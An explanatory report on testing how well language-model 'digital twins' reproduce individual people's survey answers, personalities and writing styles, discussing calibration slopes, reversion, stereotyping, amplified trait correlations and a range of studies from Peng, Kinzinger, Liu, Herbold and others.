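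The calibration slope helps here because it compares the spread of the answers with what the model knows. Peng and colleagues don't report one, but their average correlation gives a rough threshold:

calibration slope ≈ 0.197 / ratio of standard deviations

The slope exceeds 1 only if the ratio is below 0.197, which would mean that the twins' answers had less than 4% of the variance of the humans' answers. At a ratio of 0.5 the slope would be 0.39, and at 0.8 it would be 0.25. These figures are approximate because the average of a set of quotients differs from the quotient of two averages. So unless the twins' answers were nearly identical to one another, they varied less than people's answers but still more than their accuracy warranted. Making them vary more would make the simulated population more realistic but the predictions of individuals worse.

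A comparison with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, suggests that the personal records held limited information about the outcomes. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict each outcome from the same records the twins used. Unlike the twins, it could also learn from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even when it was trained on 650 people's answers, its correlation with the remaining answers stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation XGBoost reached with about 180 training answers, but only the accuracy it reached with about 75. A better method might extract more from the records, but nothing here suggests that the 500 questions contained enough information for a precise forecast and that the language model failed to use it.

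Closeness to the default is ambiguous for a similar reason. Two forecasters who know little about someone will both give middling answers, so their answers will be close even if neither has influenced the other.

The averages provide stronger evidence. An optimal guesser with little information moves towards the average of the real people, while a reverting simulation moves towards the default. In the worked example, the people average 4, the default is 5 and the twins average 4.8, so the twins have moved towards the default rather than the real average. In the mega-study, the twins' average differed from the humans' by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome, and the difference was statistically significant on 125 of the 164 outcomes. Asking only eight to ten people would be expected to produce an error of about that size. Richer personas did not bring the averages closer to the real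 ones, which suggests that the model makes errors that are shared across people and that individual records do not correct.

Running each twin twice can also show why its answers vary. If the model samples from a realistic range of answers the person might give, the two runs should agree with each other no better than either agrees with the person. If the runs agree closely with each other but poorly with the person, the model is drawing firm but wrong distinctions between people.

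### Other models, settings and training

Peng and colleagues also tried to improve their setup by replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Gemini, the newest being Gemini 3 Pro. None did significantly better, which shows that the problem was not unique to GPT-4.1. But by late 2026 all of these models were well behind the best available, so the trials don't show how current models would perform.

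Setting the temperature to 0 improved the results overall, as expected from the trade-off between guessing and sampling, because at that setting the model gives its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. The full persona still produced higher correlation than demographics, but not higher accuracy.

Shortening the persona to a tenth of its length made little difference. The shorter version replaced dozens of personality questions with a score and a percentile, such as an extraversion score at the 26th percentile.

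In one trial, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to fill in people's answers to the original survey, without showing it anything from the 19 new studies. The fine-tuned model did not significantly outperform the standard GPT-4.1 and became worse at following formatting instructions.

They also tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on ten million choices from psychology experiments. Centaur was more accurate than Llama 3.1 but did worse than GPT-4.1. This may be because it was trained on data from many people in many experiments, without practice in using a description of one person. Both Centaur and Llama ranked people better when given a persona.

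### A German test with larger gains

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much better results with a German household survey that has run since 1984. They built a twin of each of 500 participants from up to 766 of that person's answers and tested the twins on another 183 questions. The survey's licence ruled out commercial models that run on outside servers, so they used Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3, three smaller models that anyone can download.

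In one setup, Qwen 3 had an accuracy of about 0.65 with no persona, 0.706 with demographics and 0.762 with the full record. The full record thus raised accuracy by nearly 11 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the mega-study. The best correlation in any setup was 0.590, about three times the mega-study's average.

Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German answers carry more information about the individual. The answers to the test questions were probably easier to infer too. The questions were a random sample from the same survey as the record, which puts them at the shortest of the four distances described earlier. Many concerned migration, housing or employment, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Facts about someone's job and household can narrow down other facts about their life without revealing what they would think of a new policy.

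On the third of questions that were hardest for the model with no persona, the full record added 8.6 points of accuracy over demographics, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest third. A test made up mostly of easy questions will therefore understate what a persona contributes.

The variation in the answers also differed from that in the mega-study. Kinzinger and Hartmann found under-dispersion only in Gemma 4. The last column below, which is not in their paper, is the average correlation divided by the average ratio.

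| Model | Correlation | Ratio of standard deviations | Approximate calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.431 | 0.990 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.426 | 0.881 | 0.48 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.388 | 1.066 | 0.36 |

All three slopes are far below 1. Even Gemma 4, whose answers varied less than people's, made people differ about twice as much as its knowledge justified. Qwen 3's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's. That would be ideal for a simulated crowd, but it doesn't mean the model assigned the differences to the right people.

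The twins built from demographics alone show this more clearly. Across all the setups, their ratio of standard deviations averaged 0.98, while their correlation with the real answers averaged only 0.29. Their answers varied about as much as real people's, but most of that variation had little to do with the person being simulated. With the full record, the correlation rose to 0.51 and the ratio to 1.09, so the approximate slope improved from 0.29 to 0.47. Judged by spread alone, the full record would seem to have made the twins worse, because the ratio moved further from 1.

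The format of the record mattered more here than in the mega-study. In every comparison that used the full record, the models were more accurate when given the original questions and answers than when given a prose summary. For example, one participant had chosen the lowest of six options for how annoyed she gets when others take her attention away, but the summary said only that she does not react annoyed. The mega-study's summaries kept numerical scores, which may explain why they lost so little.

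Letting the models reason before answering improved the correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 but left accuracy almost unchanged. It also raised Gemma 4's ratio of standard deviations from 0.83 to 0.93. That increase alone makes Gemma 4 seem more lifelike, and here the higher correlation confirms that some of the added variation was genuine.

### People with extreme scores

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) examined people with low, middle and high scores separately, because a low average error can hide large errors for unusual people. It used Facebook posts by 125 people who had also taken a personality test. Four models read each person's posts, typically several hundred words in total, and answered a 60-item questionnaire as that person. The questionnaire measures five broad traits on a scale from 1 to 5.

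GPT-4's results for openness, the trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, show why the separation matters. When the model answered one item at a time, its average error was only 0.50 points, but the error was about 0.2 for the highest-scoring quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest-scoring quarter. The median person in the sample scored 4.25, so a model that rates almost everyone as open-minded will usually be close.

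The default answers confirm that the posts contributed little here. Without any posts, GPT-4's average error was 0.58, only slightly worse, and two much smaller models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each had an error of 0.47. The posts helped in some other cases. When Llama answered the whole questionnaire at once, they cut its error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68. But the study found no consistent benefit across models and traits, and longer texts did not reliably improve the predictions.

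However, its main comparison with the general population is too lenient. That baseline draws a random score from the population's distribution, and its error on openness was 0.68. As explained above, a random draw has a larger expected squared error than predicting the population average, so a model can beat it without knowing anything about the individual. The study also includes two baselines that are harder to beat, the population average and the midpoint of the scale.

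Large errors at the extremes also don't prove reversion. Suppose a model makes the best possible guesses and achieves a correlation of 0.5. For people who score two standard deviations above the mean, it will on average predict a score only half a standard deviation above (0.5² × 2), yet no other use of the same information would be more accurate overall. The tester can check whether this explains the errors by grouping people by their simulated scores instead of their real ones. If people with a simulated score of 4 have an average real score of 4, the predictions are as moderate as they should be. If they average 4.6, and people with a simulated score of 2 average 1.4, the simulated scores are too close to the middle.

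The study also tested whether the models lacked information or failed to use it. In another experiment, the models received each person's actual trait scores instead of the posts and had to answer the questionnaire accordingly. GPT-4 did this convincingly for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people at both extremes, and less consistently for the other three traits. Even with the scores, the smaller models often stayed close to the population baselines for at least one of the extreme groups. For those models, a longer or better record of the person would not have been enough to prevent the drift.

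GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the three smaller models are also old, so these failures may be less common in current systems. According to the study, newer commercial models may do better, particularly with long texts and explicit trait scores.

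## Measuring exaggeration and stereotyping

A simulation can move well away from the model's default answers without getting closer to the person it simulates, as many of the mega-study's twins did. It may have exaggerated something true of her, or it may have based its answers on the group she belongs to. Telling these apart requires different measurements.

Cheng and colleagues use a definition of caricature that requires both exaggeration and a recognisable subject. A simulation that had the essayist calling for state-run hospitals would misrepresent her, but it wouldn't be a caricature, because nobody would recognise her in it. Being recognisable is not in itself a fault, since her real answers are recognisable too.

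### The CoMPosT method

CoMPosT stands for context, model, persona and topic. The method compares a simulation with two others, one without the persona and one without the topic. For the essayist, a tester would collect three sets of answers: the essayist on hospital prices, an unspecified "person" on hospital prices, and the essayist with no topic specified. Cheng and colleagues generated 100 answers for each simulation.

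The next step measures individuation. The tester converts every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The tester then trains a classifier on 80% of the answers to separate the simulation's from the no-persona ones, and checks its accuracy on the other 20%. If the accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, the method stops, because a simulation that looks just like the default can't be a caricature. But high accuracy doesn't rule out reversion, because the classifier could easily pick out answers full of fences even if every one ended in the model's usual hedge.

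To measure exaggeration, the tester finds the words that are significantly more common in the no-topic answers than in the no-persona answers, and the reverse. For the essayist, the first list might contain "fence", "permit" and "newcomer", and the second "patient", "bill" and "insurer". Each word gets the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Averaging over each list gives two points, and subtracting one from the other gives an axis that runs from the topic to the persona:

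V = (average of the persona words) − (average of the topic words)

The cosine between an answer's embedding and V measures how far the answer points towards the persona. It can range from −1 to 1. Let s be the average cosine for the simulation, a the average for the no-persona answers and b the average for the no-topic answers. The exaggeration score is

(s − a) / (b − a)

Suppose the cosines are 0.10 with no persona, 0.50 with no topic and 0.40 for the simulation:

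(0.40 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.75

The simulation is three quarters of the way from an ordinary answer about hospital prices to the essayist talking about her favourite subjects. The formula can give scores outside the range of 0 to 1 that Cheng and colleagues describe. For example, a simulation with a cosine of 0.55 would score 1.13.

They applied the method to GPT-4 in 2023, using 15 personas such as "a conservative" in simulated forum comments and interviews. The classifier distinguished every persona from the default, with accuracy above 95% for each in the interviews. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than narrow ones. The nonbinary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had some of the highest exaggeration scores in both settings. When the topic was computers and electronics, for instance, the simulated nonbinary person wrote mostly about identity,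 while the person with no specified identity wrote about computers. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

One of them affects how to read the score. The simulated women had low exaggeration scores even though their answers contained gender stereotypes. The score measures how far the persona crowds out the topic, and a stereotyped answer can stay on topic. For example, "Cut the red tape and competition will bring prices down" isn't what the essayist thinks, but it would probably score low because it is entirely about hospital prices.

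### What the score can't tell about one person

For a particular person, the main problem is that the method uses no real answers, since both ends of the scale come from the model. A simulation that scores 0.75 may be accurate if the essayist really does bring up fences whenever anyone mentions a new rule, but it exaggerates her habit if she rarely does.

A simple improvement is to place her own answers about hospital prices on the same axis. If their average cosine is 0.38, she scores 0.70 and the simulation is close to her. If it is 0.20, she scores 0.25 and the simulation has exaggerated greatly. The answers should be similar in length and format, since embeddings also reflect differences between a typed reply and a polished column.

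Even then, the score doesn't show what the simulation has exaggerated. To find out, the tester can give the columnist and the simulation the same new questions and count how often each theme or position appears in their answers. Her published columns would be a misleading standard because she chose their subjects. If she writes about licences whenever a new one annoys her, fences might appear in 80% of her columns but in only 30% of her replies to questions that someone else picked. A simulation that used fences in 75% of its replies would look restrained compared with her columns, even though it used them more than twice as often as she did when answering the same questions.

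In the invented example below, the essayist and her simulation answer 20 new questions about proposed rules. Two other simulations answer the same questions. One is told only that it is a columnist who opposes regulation, and the other is told nothing about the speaker. Readers record what each answer contains without knowing its source.

| Content of the answer | Essayist | Her simulation | Camp label only | No persona |
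|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fence that keeps people out | 6 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Buyers who can't see what they are paying for | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Red tape and government waste | 1 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Opposition to the rule | 11 | 17 | 18 | 1 |

The simulation mentions the fence two and a half times as often as she does. The camp label alone rarely produces any mention of it, so the simulation is exaggerating something in her record. But she mentions red tape only once, while the simulation mentions it seven times and the label alone produces it 14 times, which points to stereotyping. The simulation also underrepresents buyers, her most frequent concern. Reversion can't explain this, because the model mentions buyers eight times when it has no persona.

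The last row alone would show that the simulation opposes too many rules, but not why. The tester could look for the reason in the six or more answers where it opposes a rule that the columnist supports. If the arguments in those answers are about fences, the tester might add some of her less famous columns to the record. If they are about red tape, removing the description of her political camp may help more.

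Matching the questions also makes it easier to judge whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose she uses the fence in six answers, and the simulation uses it in five of those and in ten others. They then differ on 11 questions, with only the simulation using the fence on ten and only she using it on one. If both were equally likely to use the image, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The tester should still ask her the same questions again a few weeks later. If she uses the fence six times the first time and ten the second, the simulation's 15 is less of an exaggeration than it seemed.

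Counting themes doesn't measure how strongly someone holds a view, so it helps to collect ratings as well. Suppose the essayist rates the rules she opposes 3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and her simulation rates the same rules 1.5. The simulation correctly opposes the rules but overstates her opposition. Readers judging the strength of a view should ignore how dramatically it is expressed, because a simulation can become more theatrical without becoming more extreme.

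### People who disagree with their group

A survey with fixed answers has no themes to count, so the useful cases are people whose views differ from those of most of their group.

Suppose 100 people in the essayist's camp consider a rule, and 70 oppose it while 30 support it. Of their simulations, 92 oppose it: those of 68 opponents and 24 supporters. The simulations are right about 74 people, slightly better than the 70 from predicting that everyone opposes the rule. But they are right about only six of the 30 people who disagree with the majority.

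That doesn't yet prove stereotyping, because if nothing in the record distinguishes the dissenters, opposition is the best guess for each of them. The tester can ask careful readers to pick out the dissenters whose records contain evidence of their views, such as the essayist's praise for the lending law. If the simulations are wrong about those people too, the group label has outweighed the evidence. The tester can also change the label and leave the rest of the record alone. If calling the essayist a progressive reverses her simulated view of hospital prices, her columns are having little effect.

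*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) had 18 models predict individual Americans' views on a range of policies and compared the predictions with the people's answers to a large election survey. On every issue, the models relied mainly on the person's party. They used other characteristics much less accurately and performed substantially worse on less common combinations, such as Black Republicans. A model that relies on party stereotypes will do worst on groups whose party is a poor guide to their views, and companies often promote simulated respondents as a way to reach those groups.

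The order of the facts in a prompt should not have mattered, but changing it while keeping the same wording could also shift the models' estimates of public support by ten percentage points or more. A tester should therefore shuffle the facts and repeat the test before concluding that a particular label caused an answer. Shor and colleagues used short profiles, so their results show what a model falls back on when it has little information about a person, but provide little evidence about a simulation built from twenty years of columns.

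Comparison with a label-only simulation is also useful when a simulation uses a richer record, because even Peng and colleagues' full-persona twins were closer to the demographics-only twins than to the people they simulated.

### Larger gaps between groups, less variety within them

Exaggeration and flattening can occur in the same set of answers. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a policy, with average ratings of 3 and 5 and a standard deviation of 2 within each group. Simulations of these people give average ratings of 2.5 and 5.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group.

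The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance of the group averages. The real averages are each 1 point from the overall average of 4, and the simulated ones are each 1.5 points from it.

| | Real people | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups | 2 | 3 |
| Variance within each group | 2² = 4 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Variance of the group averages | 1² = 1 | 1.5² = 2.25 |
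| Total variance | 5 | 2.5 |
| Total standard deviation | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| Share of variance due to group | 20% | 90% |

The simulated population is less varied than the real one, although the gap between its two groups is 50% larger. Group membership explains a fifth of the variation among the real people and nearly all of the variation among their simulations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with the lower average rates the policy higher than a random person from the other group about 24% of the time. This almost never happens among the simulations.

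A tester who looked only at the total standard deviation would conclude that the simulations differ too little, and might stretch them all away from the overall average, which would widen a gap between the groups that is already too wide. The calibration slope can mislead in the same way. If the simulations rank people within each group with a correlation of 0.5, the slope for the whole population is 0.8, which looks nearly right, but it is 0.67 between the groups and 2 within them. Testers need to calculate each measure within groups as well as across them.

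In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, found signs of both distortions in the example above when it compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal. The two distortions may have affected different questions. The overview of the same research, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

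*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven subjects from health to crime. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some subjects and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. They tended to erase differences in people's reports of their own lives, such as their access to services, and to exaggerate differences by education, sex and race on other questions. Two models could misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question. A correction that works for one model or subject may therefore make the results worse for another.

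The models' answers for each group were also less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. This is a demanding comparison because the average comes from the real survey. In the two-group example, predicting 4 for everyone misses each group's average by 1 point, while the exaggerated simulations miss by only half a point. To do worse than the overall average, the simulations would have to more than double the real gap, reverse it or get the general level of support wrong. Compressing the gap around the right average would not make them less accurate than the overall average. So the models in Ratto's study must have made other errors besides compression, or exaggerated the gap by a large amount.

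A simulation that matches overall poll results on familiar questions may not match them on unfamiliar ones. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes four experiments for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model can get the figure roughly right without simulating individuals well.

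### Personalities that are too consistent

A simulation can also exaggerate how strongly traits are related. Anxious people tend to be less resilient than others, but plenty of people are both anxious and resilient. If a model makes nearly every anxious person fragile, its simulated people will be more consistent than real ones.

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in simulations of 816 people in China. The participants had answered a 20-item questionnaire about five broad personality traits and nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, coping and self-compassion. For each simulation, a model received one person's 20 personality answers and completed the other nine questionnaires as that person. The researchers calculated the correlations between the scales separately for the people and their simulations, and regressed the simulated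 correlations on the real ones.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope was 1.42, so a real correlation of 0.30 typically became about 0.43. Here the real values are on the horizontal axis, the reverse of the calibration slope, so a slope above 1 means too much differentiation. The model made the relationships too strong but got their pattern right, with the points lying close to the line (R² = 0.92). All 12 setups that the researchers tried, using models from seven developers, had slopes above 1. Shuffling the 20 answers or asking the new questions one at a time barely changed Gemini's slope.

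An amplification of this size could noticeably reduce the number of simulated people with unusual combinations of traits. Suppose anxiety and resilience have a correlation of −0.60 among real people and −0.85 among their simulations, and that both traits follow a bell curve. About 15% of the real people would be above average on both, compared with 9% of the simulations.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models amplify correlations by removing human measurement error, and they don't regard this as a distortion. People misread questions, lose concentration or answer differently on a bad day, and these random errors make the correlations in survey data weaker than the true ones. A simulation free of these errors would show stronger correlations without exaggerating the true ones.

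They offer several kinds of evidence. The simulated answers were more consistent within each scale, with an average reliability of 0.87 compared with 0.75 for the people. Among 309 participants who had not rushed through the questionnaires, correlations were about 8% stronger than in the full sample. The researchers also added increasing amounts of random noise to a set of predictions, and the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. Finally, they used a standard formula to estimate what the human correlations would be without measurement error:

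true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

After this correction, the slopes for all the models were close to 1.

The correction is incomplete, however, because Liu and colleagues applied it only to the human answers. The simulated scales aren't perfectly reliable either, and their correlations would also rise if corrected. For the nine predicted questionnaires alone, Gemini's slope was 1.41. Using the average reliabilities, correcting only the human side gives 1.41 × 0.75, or 1.06. Correcting both sides gives

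1.41 × 0.75 / 0.87 ≈ 1.22

This calculation is rough because reliability varies from scale to scale, but it suggests that human error accounts for only about half of the amplification.

The noise test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers added the noise to a linear regression's predictions, not to a language model's answers. Any added noise weakens correlations, so the test shows that noise can hide amplification, but not that language models amplify correlations because their answers lack human error. Even with a little noise added, the regression had a larger slope than Gemini. A linear regression has no stereotypes about anxious people, so something other than stereotyping must also be able to amplify correlations.

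The cause is the narrow spread of best guesses, described earlier. If a regression's predictions have a correlation of R with the real scores, their standard deviation is only R times as large, but their covariance with each personality trait is the same. The correlation between a trait and the predictions is therefore

predicted correlation = real correlation / R

If R is 0.7, every such correlation grows by a factor of 1.43, whether or not the human answers contain any errors. The regression leaves out people's mistakes, but also everything about their resilience that a short personality test can't reveal, so some of what Liu and colleagues treat as noise may be real differences between people.

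The same reasoning can explain another of their results. Models with larger slopes also predicted individual scores more accurately, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that amplification helps the models predict. But suppose all the models make roughly the same underlying predictions and add different amounts of random variation. If that variation reduces every correlation to a fraction q of its former size, then

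accuracy = qR and slope = q/R

Less random variation raises both the slope and the accuracy, and the ratio of slope to accuracy is always 1/R². Across the five models with published figures for both, the slope ranges from 1.38 to 1.62 and the accuracy from 0.374 to 0.442, while the ratio stays between 3.6 and 3.8. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how noisy their answers were, though other explanations are possible.

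Amplified correlations are therefore a defect in a simulated crowd, whatever their cause, because real questionnaires will show weaker correlations. However, amplification is poorer evidence that a model has caricatured anyone. To test for caricature, a researcher could train a regression on the same 20 answers, add noise until it is as accurate as the language model, and compare the slopes. The comparison would suggest that the model had exaggerated the relationships between traits only if it amplified them more than the regression did.

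To check a simulation of one person, a tester can look for pairs of her answers that break the usual pattern. Most people who oppose trade licences as firmly as the essayist does might also oppose rules about what lenders must disclose, but she supports those rules. The tester can collect a dozen such pairs from her new answers, give the simulation one answer from each pair and ask it for the other. It will often be wrong, which is reasonable if nothing else in her record explains the exception. If the record does include her reasons and the simulation still gives the usual answer, it is making her views more consistent than they are.

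## Separating imitation of style from agreement in views

Readers who know the essayist's columns will probably judge a simulation of her by its voice, which is easier to copy than her views. Every sentence she has published shows how she writes, so columns about taxi permits can teach a model to sound like her on hospitals too. The model has to work out her view on hospital prices from the reasons she gives in her columns, but it can sound like her without doing this.

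A simulation can also give a person's opinion and her reasons for it in prose she would never have written. A single rating of overall resemblance can't distinguish these failures, so a tester needs separate scores for style and views.

### Four answers to the same question

The essayist from the earlier example supports the price rule so that patients can compare hospitals, but wants no further rules. Four invented simulations answer the question as follows.

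| Simulated answer | The same answer in neutral prose | Style | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This rule takes a fence down. Let patients see the bill, so they can try the hospital down the road, and then go home." | Supports the rule because patients need prices to compare hospitals. Wants no further rules. | Match | Match |
| "Another fence, this one built of price lists. Guess which small hospital ends up outside it." | Opposes the rule because the cost would shut out small hospitals. | Match | No match |
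| "I support this requirement. Patients need price information to compare hospitals. Additional regulation is unnecessary." | Supports the rule because patients need prices to compare hospitals. Wants no further rules. | No match | Match |
| "Price transparency offers potential benefits, but these must be weighed against the administrative burden." | Takes no side. Mentions benefits and costs. | No match | No match |

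Many of her readers would mistake the answer about price lists for her own writing, since it even repeats her concern for newcomers. The flat answer that begins "I support this requirement" would fool nobody, but its neutral version is identical to that of the answer that matches both her style and her views.

Over 20 questions, the scores might come out like this:

| | Views match | Views don't match | Total |
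|---|---|---|---|
| Style matches | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Style doesn't match | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

In a hypothetical test of 20 answers, a simulation gets a woman's voice right in 15 (75%) and her views right in 8 (40%). Her voice is right in 6 of the 8 answers with the right view and 9 of the 12 with the wrong view. Both rates are 75%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a convincing voice should not change anyone's confidence in the view. In a real test the ratio could be higher, because a model that uses her record well may do better on both voice and views. Testers can find out only by scoring the two separately.

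### Removing the voice, then fixing the content

To score views, someone first rewrites every answer, real and simulated, as a few plain sentences giving the position, the reasons, any conditions and how sure the speaker is. The rewrite replaces metaphors with their literal meaning, so "fence" becomes "a rule that keeps newcomers out". Judges who don't know where each answer came from then compare the simulated answer with the columnist's real one. It helps to have them also compare the model's default answer and an answer from another columnist who takes the same side. If the judges find those just as close to her real answer, the simulation has not captured her particular reasons.

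Rewriting an answer to change its style can also change the view it expresses. In *Beyond Profile*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to put a neutral passage into the tone of the Chinese writer Lu Xun, and a phrase about eliminating disasters became one about changing one's destiny. A model working in the other direction, turning the essayist's answers into neutral prose, might likewise soften a firm opinion or add a balancing clause, which would make her views look closer to the model's default than they are. A second person should therefore check each rewrite against the original.

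To score style, the tester holds the content fixed by taking a passage that the essayist wrote but the simulation has not seen, reducing it to neutral notes, and having the simulation write a passage from them. The original and the imitation make the same points, so judges have to compare the wording. The model should also write a passage from the notes with no persona, to show how much of the resemblance comes from the content alone.

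### Imitating ordinary writers

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 400 people who had written news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. GPT-4.1 summarised real texts by each person. Six models then wrote new texts from the summaries and five samples of the person's other writing. Four of these models also wrote texts from the summaries alone. Software trained to compare authorship judged whether each new text and the original came from the same person. The table gives the range of "same author" verdicts across the models.

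| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The 95–97% for news probably reflects mostly the subject or the format rather than the journalist's style, because the software's results were nearly the same when the model had seen none of the journalist's writing. The samples made a clearer difference for emails and blogs, though imitations of bloggers still failed about four times in five.

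Giving the models ten samples instead of two changed little. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse, and for emails the share of "same author" verdicts fell from 95% to 81%. The researchers suggest that a narrow set of samples shows less of a writer's range. A tester who wants the essayist's voice should therefore probably supply columns on several subjects. The study tested only style, because the summaries supplied the views, and it covered only subjects the writers had already written about.

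In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested whether models available in January 2026 could carry a person's style over to a new subject. They gave six models three product reviews by one person and asked for another in the same style, about a different kind of product. They did this for 100 Amazon reviewers and collected 2,400 imitations. They counted an imitation as successful if its embedding was close enough to those of the samples for the imitation and the samples to pass as one person's work.

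Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. All six models now have successors, so the ranking is dated.

Gemini owed much of its lead to copying. With a simple prompt, its imitations contained 743 sentences that exactly matched one in the samples, while the reviewers' own sets of reviews had only 58 sentences in common. An explicit instruction not to copy reduced the 743 only to 690. Copying can carry over an opinion along with the style. One reused sentence reads "happy with this purchase I would buy this again", which the reviewer had written about a different product. Gupta and Ishihara scored only style, so they could not tell whether the reviewers would have liked the new products. The samples didn't cover those products, but the reviewers may have written about them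 in reviews that the model didn't see.

The test was also stricter than it looks. Gupta and Ishihara chose reviewers whose own texts all resembled one another closely enough to pass, so the reviewers themselves would have scored 100% by design. A less consistent writer would sometimes fail when compared with their own work.

The model's default can affect voice as well as opinions. Although all six models were imitating the same 100 people, a classifier identified whether a review was written by a human or by a particular model with about 87% accuracy.

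### The Dennett experiment

Software can measure style without regard to views, but human judges respond to both at once. An early experiment shows how hard the judges' choices are to interpret. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and the mind. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions on themes from those works, and kept four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best.

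The researchers recruited 425 participants to find the human answer among the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, the share x that they recognised satisfies

x + (1 − x)/5 = 0.51

which gives x ≈ 0.39. On that assumption, people who knew his work well recognised about four answers in ten. Another 302 participants, all readers of philosophy blogs, did about as well as the experts. The remaining 98 were members of the general public, who had to pick out the answer of "an actual human philosopher" and did little better than chance.

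Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that on two questions, one about whether a robot could have beliefs and one about free will, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. Both subjects are among his best known, so the model had plenty of relevant text to learn from. The experts probably also had a firm idea of what he would say, and a model's answer could fit that idea better than whatever he happened to write that day.

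An expert who picks the real answer may have recognized it by something other than the view it expresses. For example, calling a fellow philosopher "Dave" or "Jerry" could give the answer away without revealing anything about Dennett's position. Experts could still pick out Dennett's answer even if all four machine answers agreed with him. An expert who picks a machine answer shows only that it fits the expert's picture of Dennett. To measure agreement, the researchers would have needed neutrally worded versions of the answers and for Dennett to say which ones he endorsed.

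The experiment therefore tested style and views together, on familiar themes. GPT-3 is also far too old for the 51% figure to be evidence about current models.

### Plausible answers from public figures

Judges who know less about the person rely even more on what seems likely. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from 30 episodes of the BBC's *Question Time*, where politicians, journalists and others answer topical questions. ChatGPT answered each question while impersonating the person who had answered it on air. A sample of 948 people, chosen to reflect the British population, then rated the real and simulated answers.

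Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and 0.22 when they saw the two side by side. "Authentic" meant likely to have come from that person, so the ratings measured plausibility, not accuracy. ChatGPT's answers also had an unfair advantage in polish, because the real speakers were improvising on television.

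Participants who compared the paired answers judged about half of the pairs dissimilar in content and about a third similar. Similarity had almost no relation to how authentic an answer seemed (a correlation of −0.16), so an answer could express an opinion the politician does not hold and still seem authentic.

ChatGPT's wording also differed from that of the real speakers. They used phrases such as "I think" far more often, while ChatGPT used a more varied vocabulary and repeated more of the question. A program could tell the two kinds of answer apart with 89% accuracy, but participants didn't seem to judge ChatGPT's answers less favorably because of their style.

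However, participants rated real answers 0.46 standard deviations less authentic when the researchers attributed them to the wrong public figure. Participants apparently noticed when an answer clashed with the speaker's public image. A stereotyped answer would easily pass that check because it matches what people expect the speaker to say.

The study measured how plausible whole answers were and, separately, how similar their content was. The researchers asked topical questions and did not choose them for being new to the speakers.

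### What friends notice

*Individual Turing Test*, a study from March 2026, asked seven acquaintances of one person and five strangers to choose among that person's real replies and simulated ones. Strangers chose some of the simulations at least as often as the real replies, whereas acquaintances chose the real replies most often. The prompts included everyday conversation and personal opinions. Fine-tuning captured the person's chat style better, while systems that looked up old messages did better on opinions and preferences. A developer who judged the methods by chat style alone could choose the wrong one for predicting opinions.

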